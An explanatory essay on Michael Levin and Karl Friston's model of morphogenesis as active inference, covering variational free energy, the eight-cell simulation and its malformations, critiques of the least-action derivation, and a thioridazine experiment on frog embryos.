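# Michael Levin and Karl Friston on morphogenesis as active inference

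## The problem of how cells find their place, and the idea of free energy

Morphogenesis is the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body or an organ. Biologists mostly study it through genes, proteins and the chemical signals that pass between cells. In *Knowing one's place* (2015), the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the developmental biologist Michael Levin and colleagues instead treated the growth of a body as a problem of inference. In their account, each cell has to infer from the signals it receives which part of the body it belongs to, and then move and send out signals accordingly. They took the mathematics from Friston's work on the brain. Their evidence was a simulation of eight cells, which they offered as a proof of principle and not as a theory of any particular animal.

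### Bodies that stop at the right shape

A salamander that loses a leg grows a new one, and the growth stops when the leg has the right size and form. In many species, an early embryo cut in two becomes two whole animals. Developmental biologists use the term target morphology for the finished arrangement of cells at which growth or repair stops. The stopping is harder to explain than the growth. If cells followed a fixed series of steps, each half of a cut embryo should produce half a body.

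The number of cells can change too. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe a case that dates back to the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser in the 1940s. A newt's kidney tubule is normally a ring of eight to ten cells in cross-section. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, but fewer of them form each ring, so the tubule comes out the same. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around on itself to form the ring, leaving the usual hollow in the middle. The same structure can therefore form through different mechanisms, either by joining several cells or by bending one.

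The genome must in some sense contribute most of the plan for a body, since newt eggs produce newts. But a list of the genes and proteins that a limb requires does not yet explain the limb's shape. Friston and colleagues point out that detailed genetic data have not in general allowed anyone to predict what large-scale form will result, or how it will deform. Working backward from the form to its components is just as hard, so a doctor who wanted to correct a birth defect would not know which of the thousands of components to adjust.

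In flatworms, the target can change without a change in the genes. Levin bathed planarian worms in a chemical that made them grow two heads, then took them out and cut them up. According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), every piece became another two-headed worm, and so did the pieces of later generations, until a different chemical restored the normal form.

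Two older theories explain part of this. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that two chemicals that react with each other and diffuse at different speeds can form stable spots or stripes from an almost even mixture. The pattern comes from the chemistry, so no cell needs a plan. In 1969 the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells have positional information. A chemical is concentrated at one end of a tissue and thins out towards the other. Each cell detects the local concentration and switches on different genes above and below certain thresholds.

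Friston and Levin thought that neither molecular detail nor the existing models adequately explained what is *sufficient* for a complex shape to arise, repair itself and then stop. This is a bit hard on Wolpert, who set out to explain how a pattern keeps its proportions when the tissue changes size. Still, a gradient only helps if something restores it after an injury and the cells respond to it in the right way. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) make roughly the same complaint about spatial fields in general, which they find helpful but insufficient without knowing how cells interpret them. The 2015 model still uses gradients. Its cells sense chemical concentrations, and every cell also has the same model of what those readings ought to be once the body is finished.

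### What a cell can sense and what it can do

A cell has no direct access to the tissue around it. The outside affects the inside only through the membrane, where chemicals bind to receptors. The cell affects its surroundings by releasing molecules or by moving, which it does with protein filaments just under the membrane. The receptors make up its sensory states, and the filaments and the release of molecules make up its active states. Together, these states form a Markov blanket, which statistically separates a system's internal states from everything outside. This means that someone who already knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside of the cell by looking at the outside. Neighbouring cells count as outside, so a cell can only infer what they are from the signals they send.

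To infer anything, a cell needs a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce the signals a system senses. For the cell, the hidden cause is its place in the body and the signal, *s*, is the mixture of chemicals at its receptors. The model consists of a prior, *p*(place), which gives the probability of each place before any signal arrives, and a likelihood, *p*(*s* | place), which gives the probability of each signal for a cell in that place. In the 2015 proposal, the likelihood describes the *finished* body, and the authors suppose that the genes fix its parameters.

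The idea is that quantities inside a cell, such as the concentrations of certain molecules, vary as the probabilities should, without the cell doing any explicit calculation. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution that internal states encode in this way. Whether a cell has beliefs in any fuller sense is a separate question.

### Surprise and variational free energy

Surprise, in the technical sense used here, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a generative model assigns to a sensed signal, −ln *p*(*s*). A signal with a probability of 1 has zero surprise, and less probable signals have higher surprise.

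Surprise is awkward to compute. To get *p*(*s*) one has to add up the probability of the signal under every possible hidden cause, and with many causes that interact this quickly becomes impossible in practice. Variational free energy, *F*, is a substitute that avoids the sum:

$$F = -\ln p(s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\text{place} \mid s)\big)$$

The first term is the surprise. In the second, *q* is the cell's current belief about its place, and *p*(place | *s*) is the belief it should have after sensing *s*, according to Bayes' rule. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions. Here it is the sum, over all places, of *q* times the logarithm of *q*/*p*(place | *s*). This sum is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

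At first sight this only makes matters worse, since the formula contains both the surprise and the correct answer. But the same quantity can take another form:

$$F = \sum_{\text{place}} q(\text{place})\,\big[\ln q(\text{place}) - \ln p(s, \text{place})\big]$$

Here *p*(*s*, place) is the prior times the likelihood. The right-hand side uses only the cell's belief and its generative model, both of which the cell already has. If the cell's chemistry changes in whatever direction lowers *F*, its belief moves towards the Bayesian one without the cell having to calculate the Bayesian one first.

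### A cell with two possible places

Suppose a cell may belong at place A or at place B, with a prior of 0.5 for each. The signal it senses has a probability of 0.3 at A and 0.1 at B. The overall probability of the signal is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the surprise is −ln 0.2 = 1.609.

By Bayes' rule, the cell should now put 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. If it still holds 0.5 and 0.5, the gap between its current belief and the Bayesian one is 0.144, which makes the free energy *F* 1.753. Revising the belief to 0.75 and 0.25 removes the gap and lowers *F* to 1.609.

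The cell cannot lower *F* any further by changing its beliefs, but it can by moving. If it moves to a spot where the signal it senses has a probability of 0.6 at A and 0.2 at B, the overall probability of that signal is 0.4, and *F* drops to −ln 0.4 = 0.916.

| | Belief (A / B) | Surprise | Gap (KL) | Free energy *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal arrives, belief unrevised | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.144 | 1.753 |
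| Cell revises its belief | 0.75 / 0.25 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Cell moves | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |

Active inference means lowering free energy both through perception, which revises the cell's belief, and through action, such as moving, which changes what the cell senses. In this example, the move gives the cell a signal that fits its model better, but leaves it no surer of its place than before because the new signal still favours A by three to one. With other numbers, a move could also settle whether the cell's place is A or B.

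In this scheme, a cell can act to change the signals it receives until they fit its generative model. The model therefore works partly like a thermostat's setting, which the thermostat makes the room's temperature match. Friston and colleagues note that the hidden states in a model need not exist, provided that action can bring about the signals they would cause. This makes the approach usable for embryos. At the start of development there is no finished body to infer, but if all the cells act to receive the signals that a finished body would produce, they may end up building one.

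How surprising a place is depends on the system's model. If a cell's model describes the inside of a body, an empty dish is a very improbable place, so a cell that only lowers surprise would not do best to sit somewhere quiet and sense nothing. But this means that most of the explanation depends on the generative model. Free energy accounts for how cells get to the target morphology, given a model that describes it, but leaves open how real cells could contain such a model.

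### How much weight a signal carries

In the example above, the signal was treated as accurate. But receptors are noisy, and a cell that responded to every fluctuation would never settle. Precision, the inverse of variance, determines how much weight a signal or a prior belief carries.

A cell's prior might put it 10 micrometres from the edge of a tissue, with a variance of 4 and so a precision of 0.25. A chemical signal indicates 20 micrometres, with a variance and precision of 1. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate is the average of the two distances weighted by precision, (0.25 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 1.25, or 18 micrometres. If the signal still indicates 20 micrometres but its variance rises to 16, its precision falls to 0.0625 and the estimate drops to 12 micrometres, because the signal now carries less weight.

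In simulations, precision is a weight on prediction error, the difference between the signal a cell senses and the signal it predicts. A cell with high signal precision responds strongly to a small error, while a cell with low precision largely ignores the error and stays with its prior. Precision is therefore a natural place to look for faults, since a cell with a good model of the body may still go wrong by giving the signals too much or too little weight.

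### The principle, and the other free energy

Friston's more general claim, the free energy principle, is that systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings can be described as minimizing variational free energy. He first developed it for the brain in the mid-2000s. The 2015 paper relies on a mathematical result that any random dynamical system with a Markov blanket has a variational free energy that its internal and active states descend. No experiment on embryos could refute this result, but experiments can test a particular generative model, with particular signals and precisions, by checking its predictions about what cells will do.

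Levin and Friston write that they assume only that the world is a random dynamical system, but their derivation also requires, among other things, a Markov blanket and a system that settles over time into a characteristic set of states. The second condition is more plausible for an adult body, which keeps returning to its form, than for an embryo, which passes through each stage once.

Variational free energy is also easy to confuse with the thermodynamic free energy of physics and chemistry. At constant temperature, thermodynamic free energy is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy. It has units of energy and limits how much work the system can do. A protein folds because its folded shape has less thermodynamic free energy than its unfolded shape. Variational free energy has no physical units and depends on a probability model. The value of 1.609 in the worked example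 does not depend on the cell's temperature or how much sugar it burns.

Variational free energy is named for its algebraic likeness to thermodynamic free energy. Both are an average "energy" minus an entropy, but in the variational case the energy is −ln *p*(*s*, place) and the entropy is that of the belief *q*. Friston and colleagues make the two easy to confuse by using the term "thermodynamic free energy" in their derivation for the quantity that plays the part of surprise. They say plainly that the two are distinct only in their conclusion. They expect the two to connect for the simple equilibrium systems of textbook statistical mechanics. For living tissue, which is far from equilibrium, they only raise the possibility of a connection, for instance by treating the surroundings as a heat bath that drives the inside of the cell. They write that such questions "remain an outstanding challenge".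 A fall in free energy in one of their simulations is therefore no evidence about a tissue's energy budget.

### The authors and the Allen Discovery Center

When they wrote the 2015 paper, Friston and Biswa Sengupta were at the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging in London, Giovanni Pezzulo was at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, and Levin was at the Center for Regenerative and Developmental Biology at Tufts University in Massachusetts. From 2020 on, Levin's papers on the subject give his address as the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts. The Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, which the Microsoft co-founder set up to fund bioscience, announced that center in March 2016 with Levin as its head. The group provided $10 million over four years, with the potential for $20 million over eight, according to the Allen Institute's *The Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group announces Allen Discovery Center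 at Tufts*. An undated Allen Institute list gives the center's active years as 2016 to 2022, with no explanation of what ended. Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) still use the address in *BraiNCA*, and the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University's *Our Team*, also undated, lists Levin as principal investigator. Some of the lab's money now comes from Astonishing Labs, a company interested in AI that draws on biology beyond the nervous system. Pezzulo and Levin disclose a sponsored research agreement with the company.

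## The 2015 model, in which identical cells share one plan of the body

A cell in an embryo finds its place mostly by sensing signals from other cells. But those cells release the right signals only once they have found their own places, and at the start none of them has. Friston and colleagues compare this circular problem to the chicken and the egg.

Their solution is to give every cell the same model of the whole finished body. For each place in the body, the model specifies which signals a cell there should release and which it should sense. Each cell has to infer only which of these places is its own. At the start, any cell could end up in the head or the tail, much as a stem cell can turn into many kinds of tissue. Once a cell's inference slightly favours one place, the cell releases slightly more of the signals that belong there, which changes what all the other cells sense. If all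 goes well, these small differences reinforce one another until each cell has settled on a different place.

### What a cell senses and what it predicts

The simulation has eight cells on a flat surface, and each can release four chemical signals. Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues restate the model with its equations in *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* (2022).

Each cell has three kinds of reading. It senses the levels of its own four signals, *c*. It senses its position, *x*, from chemical gradients that come from outside the group and change evenly across the surface. It also senses the total concentration of each signal around it, λ, to which all the cells contribute. For cell *i*, this total is

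$$\lambda_i = \tau \sum_j c_j\, e^{-k d_{ij}}$$

where *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between cells *i* and *j*, and *k* sets how fast a signal fades with distance. If *k* is 0.693, the signal halves with every unit of distance, so a cell that releases one unit adds 0.5 to the total at a distance of one and 0.25 at a distance of two. The factor τ is developmental time. It makes the cells steadily more sensitive to these totals, as they would be if they kept adding receptors.

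A cell's belief about its place rests on eight internal numbers, μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>8</sub>, one for each place. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\sigma_p = \frac{e^{\mu_p}}{\sum_q e^{\mu_q}}$$

When all eight numbers are zero, each place has a probability of 0.125. If one number rises to 3 and the rest stay at zero, its place has a probability of 0.74 and each of the others has 0.037.

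The cell predicts its readings by averaging over the eight places, weighted by these probabilities. An undecided cell therefore predicts a blend of head, body and tail. Subtracting the predictions from the readings gives three prediction errors:

$$\varepsilon_c = c - C^*\sigma, \qquad \varepsilon_x = x - X^*\sigma, \qquad \varepsilon_\lambda = \lambda - \Lambda^*\sigma$$

The starred tables are the plan of the body. *C*\* gives the signals that a cell should release at each place, *X*\* gives the coordinates of each place, and Λ\* gives the total concentrations there in the finished body. Since Λ\* can be calculated from the other two, 48 numbers specify the whole plan: four signal levels and two coordinates for each of eight places.

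All cells release the same one of the four signals, which mainly sets the spacing between cells. Each of the other three can be on or off, which allows eight combinations. The target body uses four of these combinations as cell types, so some places share a cell type and differ only in position.

Because of the spacing signal, the error cannot vanish until the cells spread out, whatever they infer about their places. If all eight cells stayed piled up at one point with fully sensitive receptors, each would sense eight units of the signal. The plan predicts less than that at every place, because in the finished body the other seven cells are some distance away.

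### How belief, movement and secretion change

The model treats noise as following a bell curve. Free energy then reduces, apart from constants, to a sum of squared errors plus a term for the prior:

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Pi_1\big(|\varepsilon_c|^2 + |\varepsilon_x|^2 + |\varepsilon_\lambda|^2\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pi_2|\mu|^2$$

Π<sub>1</sub> is the precision of the signals and Π<sub>2</sub> that of the prior. Each cell changes its belief, its position and its secretion in whatever direction lowers its own *F*. Writing *s* for the three readings together and ε for the three errors together, and leaving out some terms for velocity and acceleration, the updates are

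$$\begin{aligned}
\text{belief:} \quad & \dot\mu = -\Pi_1\,(\partial\varepsilon/\partial\mu)^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon - \Pi_2\,\mu \\
\text{movement:} \quad & \dot x = -\Pi_1\,(\partial s/\partial x)^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon \\
\text{secretion:} \quad & \dot c = -\Pi_1\,\varepsilon_c
\end{aligned}$$

Pio-Lopez and colleagues print the belief update with the derivative taken with respect to the cell's active states instead of its internal ones. This looks like a misprint, since differentiating *F* with respect to μ gives the version above. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) adapt the same model in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* and also use the derivative with respect to internal states.

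The cell's belief about its place shifts towards the mixture of places that best predicts its current readings. The cell moves along the concentration gradients until its readings match its predictions. If it senses less of its own signal than it predicts, it releases more. To follow a gradient, a cell has to detect a difference in concentration across its body, so it needs receptors spread over its surface and can't be too small compared with the gradient.

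Friston and colleagues set the log precision of the signals to 2 and that of the prior to −2, giving precisions of about 7.4 and 0.14. Such a weak prior lets the eight internal numbers lie far apart, so softmax usually puts most of the probability on one place. They interpret this as a prior belief that the cell has a definite place, without specifying which. That seems fair for the distribution as a whole, although the prior term in the update pulls every μ weakly towards zero, where all places are equally probable.

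They also give the log precision of the receptor noise as −16, but the minus sign is probably a mistake. With a log precision of −16, the noise would drown out every signal, yet they describe it as very low. Palacios and colleagues use a precision of e<sup>16</sup> in their version.

### Eight cells form a head, a body and a tail

All eight cells started at the same point, with small random differences in their beliefs. The simulation ran for 32 steps, each representing several minutes of development. The cells scattered quickly towards the target locations and differentiated into their types at about the eighth step. Their total free energy rose briefly at the start and then fell steeply. The authors attributed the rise to the cells dispersing a little too fast on the first step.

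The result was imperfect but had a recognizable head, body and tail. Friston and colleagues had stopped the run early to show what the cells were still unsure about. Some head cells still assigned some probability to places in the body, and body and tail cells were similarly confused, but there was no confusion between head and tail. One would expect this pattern if the cells were using the signals around them, because signal concentrations are more similar in neighbouring regions. Friston and colleagues report that the confusion cleared up when they let the run continue, but they do not show those results.

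They then cut an embryo in two after eight steps of normal development, separating the prospective head cells from the prospective tail cells. They duplicated the cells in each half as a stand-in for cell division, and the copies kept the positions and partial differentiation of the originals. Over the next 32 steps, the cells in each half became slightly less specialized and then rebuilt the whole body, which took longer in the half made of head cells.

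This is a success for the model, because the same updates that build the body also rebuild it, without a separate procedure for repair. But the duplication restored the number of cells to eight, the number of places in the plan. With seven cells, one place would stay empty and the signals would never quite match. The model therefore does not explain Fankhauser's newts, whose kidney tubules keep their form with fewer, larger cells.

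Friston and colleagues also produced malformations by changing how strongly the signals affected the cells, while leaving the plan as it was.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker response to the outside gradients | Cells do not migrate far enough and stay unsure of their places |
| Stronger response to the vertical gradient | The body comes out vertically compressed |
| Doubled response to a cell's own signals | Migration and differentiation fail, and the whole body is stunted |
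| Weaker response to the signal of head cells | The head is too small |
| Weaker response to the signal of body cells | Body cells fail to differentiate |

The compressed body is the easiest to follow. If the plan predicts a vertical reading of 4 and the cell's receptors double every reading, the cell stops at a height of 2, where its reading matches the prediction but its position is wrong. The stunted body is less clear, because the paper's text attributes it to doubled sensitivity, whereas the figure caption describes a decrease.

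I think these results are more informative to a modeller than the successful run, because they link a particular fault to a particular deformity.

### Whether the cells are bound to succeed

Friston and colleagues write that each cell should "in principle" come to infer its unique place, and then that this is "guaranteed". They reason that free energy is lowest when every cell is in a different place and has correctly inferred which one. Even if that is true, it shows only that the finished body is a good end point, not that the cells will reach it.

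A process that only lowers free energy can get stuck in a local minimum. For example, two cells might both settle near the same place and leave another place empty. To fill it, one of them would have to move past other cells while holding a belief that fits neither place well, and its free energy might have to rise on the way.

Each cell lowers its own free energy, but its movements and secretions change the readings of the other seven. A step that lowers one cell's free energy can raise another's, so the total need not fall at every step, even if the steps are very small.

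Small random differences in the cells' starting beliefs break the symmetry between them. If the cells began at the same point with exactly the same beliefs, and no noise disturbed them, they would sense the same concentrations, make the same moves and never separate.

No cell has to reach a particular place. The cells are interchangeable, so any of the 8! = 40,320 ways of assigning one cell to each place gives the same body. Strictly, there are therefore 40,320 equally good minima, although Friston and colleagues speak of a unique one. This interchangeability makes the task easier than it sounds, though still far from trivial. If each cell picked a place at random, only about one in 416 of the 8<sup>8</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible outcomes would fill every place.

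Later work by some of the same authors is more cautious. Palacios and colleagues found that small random changes to the cells' starting positions did not affect the final arrangement in their version. But they simulated only the last stage of assembly, and they report that starting the cells too far from the final arrangement can prevent a bounded structure from forming. Kuchling, Fields and Levin (2022), in *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales*, write that agents with the same kind of generative model quickly converge on a stable configuration. They cite the morphogenesis simulations as an example, but a stable configuration is not necessarily the right one.

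The simulated cells probably rely heavily on the outside gradients. Friston and colleagues say that the scheme can run without these gradients, but that including them made the solution more robust in groups of more than four cells. The main simulation has eight. With the gradients, even a lone cell could move to the coordinates of a place in the plan and release the signals that belong there, which would bring two of its three errors to zero. It could tell whether other cells had filled the remaining places only from the total concentrations. The model as simulated is therefore closer to Wolpert's positional information than the chicken-and-egg problem suggests.

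Without the gradients, a cell's readings would depend only on its distances from the other cells. The body could then form facing in any direction, or as its own mirror image, because the cells' readings would be the same in each case.

### What the model explains and what the authors supplied

The eight-cell body appears at the end of the simulation because its coordinates are in every cell from the start. The authors also supplied the signals for each place, the rate at which signals fade, the outside gradients and the number of cells, which never divide in the main run. The simulation itself shows how cells with this information can arrange themselves, including which cell goes where, by what path, and how the group recovers from a cut.

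Friston and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their generative model "fairly arbitrary" and say that they chose four signals largely for aesthetic reasons, to draw a parallel with the genetic code. They reply that the framework does not depend explicitly on such choices, and that others could add more realistic genetics and signalling. They also suggest that a model with several levels might suit real development better, since a body takes shape at several scales.

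The reply is correct, but if the framework can accommodate almost any target and any signal code, the success of one simulation is weak evidence that real cells work this way. The authors propose testing this with dynamic causal modelling, which neuroscientists use to fit models to recordings of brain activity and to compare how well rival models explain them. Applied to growing tissue, the method would estimate reaction rates instead of the strengths of neural connections, and it would use measured chemical concentrations instead of neural activity. The comparison could show that a simpler model explains the data better than one in which cells share a plan.

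Palacios and colleagues specified less in advance. They gave 16 cells no target shape, only rules about which of three cell types should exchange signals. The cells arranged themselves with one internal cell in the centre, a layer of a second type around it and the third type on the outside. The researchers had not specified how many cells of each type there should be or where they should go. This shows that a plan need not be a list of coordinates. However, Palacios and colleagues describe the rules as carefully crafted, and small changes to how fast the signals faded altered the final arrangement. A layered ball is also a much less specific target than a body with a head and tail at opposite ends.

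### Genes as the plan, and epigenetic processes as its use

In the authors' biological interpretation, the genes encode the parameters of the generative model, which are the numbers in the starred tables. These parameters specify what a cell should release and expect if it is in a given place, but they cannot specify which place it is in, because all the cells have the same genes.

A cell has to infer its place from the signals by using the model in reverse, which statisticians call inverting the model. Friston and colleagues associate this inversion with epigenetic processes. Biologists normally use "epigenetic" for changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence alone, but here it covers a loop in which signals bind to receptors, the chemistry inside the cell responds, and the cell switches on the genes for the signals that fit its inferred place.

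This neatly explains how cells with identical genes can become different, but it is an interpretation, not a finding. The simulation contains no genes or proteins, and Friston, Levin and their co-authors write that the signal-dependent switching of genes "could be a metaphor" for epigenetic processes. Testing the interpretation would require identifying which molecules carry the belief and which carry the prediction error.

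The two-headed flatworms are hard to explain if the plan is entirely genetic, because their target changed while their genes did not. Friston and colleagues mention these worms and suggest that cells might learn some of the parameters as the body grows. They compare this to robots that build a model of their own bodies and use it to recover from damage. But the cells in the 2015 simulation only infer their places and never revise the plan, so nothing that happens to them could give their descendants a different target. Palacios and colleagues attribute the priors in such models to natural selection, which favours organisms whose models fit their surroundings. Selection could explain the worm's usual plan, but not a change of plan within a single lifetime.

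## Malformation as mistaken inference, and what has been tested

A planarian flatworm that loses its head and tail normally regrows one of each. Its cells exchange ions and small molecules through gap junctions, which are channels between neighbouring cells. Levin produced two-headed worms by briefly blocking these channels with a drug, and the change persisted after the drug was gone.

The worm's genes are unchanged, so sequencing them would not reveal the fault. Levin and his co-authors look for it in how the cells process signals. In the 2015 model, a cell with a correct plan can still infer the wrong position if the signals it receives are distorted or it weights them wrongly. It then moves and releases signals as if it belonged there, which can cause errors in its neighbours too.

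Franz Kuchling, Friston, the physicist Georgi Georgiev and Levin applied this idea to flatworms in *Morphogenesis as Bayesian inference* (2020). According to Pio-Lopez and colleagues, Kuchling's team simulated worms with two heads or two tails by changing parameters outside the generative model. To model the first steps towards cancer, the team also made one cell infer wrongly what it should sense and how it should act within the group. Other changes to the inference process rescued the body, again without altering the generative model.

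This shows how a body could go wrong once, but a temporary error of inference does not explain why the real worms regrow two heads long after the drug is gone. Either the plan must have changed or the two-headed body must be a second stable arrangement that survives amputation.

### The derivation from least action

Kuchling's group also argued that inference by cells follows from a principle of physics. In classical mechanics, the Lagrangian *L* is usually a system's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, and the action *S* is the Lagrangian added up over time:

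$$S = \int L\,dt$$

Hamilton's principle, often called the principle of least action, states that a system moving between two points in a fixed time takes a path for which the action is stationary, usually a minimum. If someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later, with gravity at 10 m/s², the action of its real path is −33.3 joule-seconds. The action would be −25 if the ball rose to the same height and fell again at a steady speed, and 0 if it never left the hand.

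*Forced Friends* (Radomski and Dołęga, 2024) reconstructs how Kuchling's group got from Hamilton's principle to cells. The principle applies to systems that conserve energy, so the group first added a term for friction, the Rayleigh dissipation function, and applied the result to the average motion of many particles. They then rewrote the action as surprise added up along a path, and finally replaced surprise with variational free energy. On this reading, a growing tissue that follows the path of least action is also performing inference.

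Pio-Lopez and colleagues restate the link between motion and surprise in an equation:

$$\dot x = (Q-\Gamma)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x) + \omega, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

Here *x* is the state of the whole system, ω is random noise, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of finding the system in each state once it has settled. The script ℒ here is surprise, not the Lagrangian above. The Γ term moves the system towards less surprising states, while the *Q* term moves it between equally surprising ones. Suppose a cell's position has a variance of 4 around some spot, with Γ equal to 1 and no *Q* term. At 8 micrometres from the spot, the cell drifts back at 8/4 = 2 micrometres per unit of time, and at 2 micrometres, at 0.5.

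The example also shows that the equation requires few assumptions about cells. Anything that keeps returning to its usual states in this way, living or not, moves on average towards lower surprise, because *p*(*x*) is higher for more usual states.

### Friction, averages and the choice of system

Rayleigh meant his function for vibrations. It assumes that speeds are low and that friction is proportional to the present speed alone. Radomski and Dołęga doubt that living tissue meets these conditions. The approximation may be quite good for the drag on a cell creeping through fluid. But a cell also loses energy as heat from its chemistry, and Rayleigh knew that his function did not extend easily to heat.

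Their second objection is to the averaging. Individual particles do not follow the modified principle, and their average may do so only over a very long time, possibly billions of years, whereas an embryo develops in days or weeks. The 2015 model is also about how each cell finds its own place, and the average motion of a group gives little information about that.

They also think averaging gives the modeller too much freedom. If a group of cells loses energy in a way the friction term can't describe, the modeller can redraw the boundary to include whatever receives the energy, and keep enlarging the system until the whole satisfies the principle. Almost anything can satisfy it without a theory of which groupings are legitimate.

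The derivation also requires ergodicity. An ergodic system eventually explores all its possible states, and the share of time it spends in a region equals the probability of finding it there. Radomski and Dołęga point out that nobody has proved ergodicity for systems that dissipate energy.

They conclude that the free energy principle cannot be equivalent to Hamilton's principle. If it were, it would apply only to systems that conserve energy, which excludes organisms. They accept a looser analogy, since both principles use the same kind of mathematics to minimize a quantity. Ohm's law for electric current and Poiseuille's law for fluid in a pipe are more closely analogous than these two principles, yet nobody would use one law as evidence for the other.

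This seems to be a valid objection to the claim that physics requires cells to minimize variational free energy. It weakens the simulations much less, because anyone can write their update rules without mentioning action. But the rules then need support from experiments.

*Physics of Life Reviews* published several comments on the 2020 paper, and those that took a position were gentler. Annila (2020), in *The art of abstraction*, praised the modelling but objected that it "only correlates inputs with outputs", whereas in reality causes lead to effects. In Annila's view, a growing system does not know where it is on its way to its final form. It consumes free energy until it approaches a steady state, much as a cell follows a chemical gradient until the gradient vanishes. Annila treats this physical free energy and the variational kind as roughly the same, which Friston and Levin had been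 careful not to do in 2015.

*"Constraining" the probability toward a specified attractor* (2020) was supportive. It used Fankhauser's newts, which the eight-cell model does not explain, to argue that neither the cells nor the genome alone can set the width of a duct. Fields and Marcianò discussed the boundary between a system and its surroundings in *Markov blankets are general physical interaction surfaces* (2019), and Chung and Vaidya also commented, in *Self-organization in physical and biological systems* (2020). Kuchling, Friston and colleagues replied in *Integrating variational approaches to pattern formation into a deeper physics* in July 2020, four years before Radomski and Dołęga's critique, so the reply does not answer that critique.

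### Too much or too little weight on the signals

The malformations in the 2015 paper came from changing how strongly signals affected the cells. Pio-Lopez and colleagues changed precision instead. They again used eight cells, and their target body, based on a planarian, had head, pharynx, intestinal and tail cells.

| Setting in all eight cells | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensory precision too high | All become intestinal cells and stay roughly in a circle |
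| Prior for intestinal identity too strong | All behave as intestinal cells for 28 steps, then partly recover |
| Sensory precision too low | Intestinal cells never differentiate, and only one pharynx cell does so properly |

Pio-Lopez and colleagues attribute the first result to cells responding to local cues without regard to context. The starting positions probably matter too, because the cells begin close together near the centre, where the intestine belongs. If they give their first readings too much weight, they may commit to an intestinal identity before they have spread out. The researchers compare the outcome to a tumour made of one cell type. The size of the intestinal mass increased with the number of cells that had excessive precision.

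The cells with a strong prior did better because their signals eventually outweighed the prior, but they didn't recover fully, and some head and tail cells remained slightly out of place. Pio-Lopez and colleagues compare this recovery to that of tadpoles with scrambled faces, whose eyes and jaws move by unusual routes until the face is normal.

They also simulated a treatment. When two of the eight cells had excessive sensory precision, one head cell stayed near the intestine and never fully differentiated. When the researchers reduced both the signals these two cells released and their sensitivity to signals from other cells, all eight cells reached their places with the right identities.

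Pio-Lopez and colleagues consider this effect hard to predict without their framework. It is not so surprising given the equations, because a cell's response depends on both its sensitivity and its precision, and lowering one can offset an excess of the other. The offset was not certain to work, however, because lower sensitivity also changes the readings that the cell compares with the plan. The team left testing in living embryos for later.

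### The parallel with schizophrenia and autism

Computational psychiatry uses models of inference to study mental disorders, and precision plays a large part in it. In active inference, a person moves by predicting the sensations the movement would produce, and the reflexes then bring those sensations about. For this to work, the brain has to lower the precision of the signals showing that the body is still at rest. Researchers call this sensory attenuation.

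In one experiment, people reproduce a force that a device has just applied to their hand. Healthy people press too hard because they underestimate the force they produce themselves. People with schizophrenia are more accurate, which suggests that they attenuate self-produced sensations less. One hypothesis about autism also involves sensory precision that is too high relative to that of prior beliefs. Modellers propose that hallucinations and delusions involve the reverse, prior beliefs that are too precise.

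Pio-Lopez and colleagues draw a parallel between these proposals and the malformed bodies in their model, because the same parameter is wrong in both. They state that they are not matching particular mental disorders with particular birth defects, that culture and social factors shape psychiatric conditions, and that their model covers only some computational aspects. The parallel is still rather loose. Schizophrenia appears under both excessive sensory precision and excessive prior precision, so it would be hard to find a malformation that did not fit.

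### The thioridazine experiment

The parallel led to an experiment. In active inference models of the brain, dopamine helps set sensory precision. Pio-Lopez and colleagues reasoned that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors might lower precision in embryos too, even outside the nervous system. They chose thioridazine, which doctors have used to treat schizophrenia.

They exposed embryos of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* to 90 μM of the drug between stages 12.5 and 26, roughly from the end of gastrulation, when the main tissue layers have formed, to the early tailbud stage. They examined the animals under a microscope at stage 45, the swimming tadpole stage. They ran six trials of 100 embryos each, with untreated controls.

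| Defect | Treated embryos, trials 1 to 6 | Treated total | Control total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal face | 12, 2, 2, 55, 0, 10 | 81 (13.5%) | 0 |
| Edema (swelling from fluid) | 4, 1, 1, 46, 18, 6 | 76 (12.67%) | 9 (1.5%) |
| Too little pigment | 7, 1, 1, 22, 1, 11 | 43 (7.17%) | 0 |
| Kinked body | 4, 4, 4, 1, 2, 14 | 29 (4.83%) | 14 (2.33%) |
| Cleft cement gland | 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 19 | 27 (4.5%) | 0 |
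| Malformed gut | 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 12 (2%) | 7 (1.17%) |

The fourth trial accounted for 55 of the 81 abnormal faces and 46 of the 76 edemas. Without it, the rates would be 5.2% and 6%. The second and third trials have identical counts for all six defects in the treated embryos, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The averages are uncertain because the trials differ so much. The mean of 13.5 abnormal faces per trial is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero. Still, abnormal faces appeared in five of the six treated trials and in none of the controls, and pale embryos appeared in all six treated trials. The drug very probably harmed the embryos, though how often is unclear.

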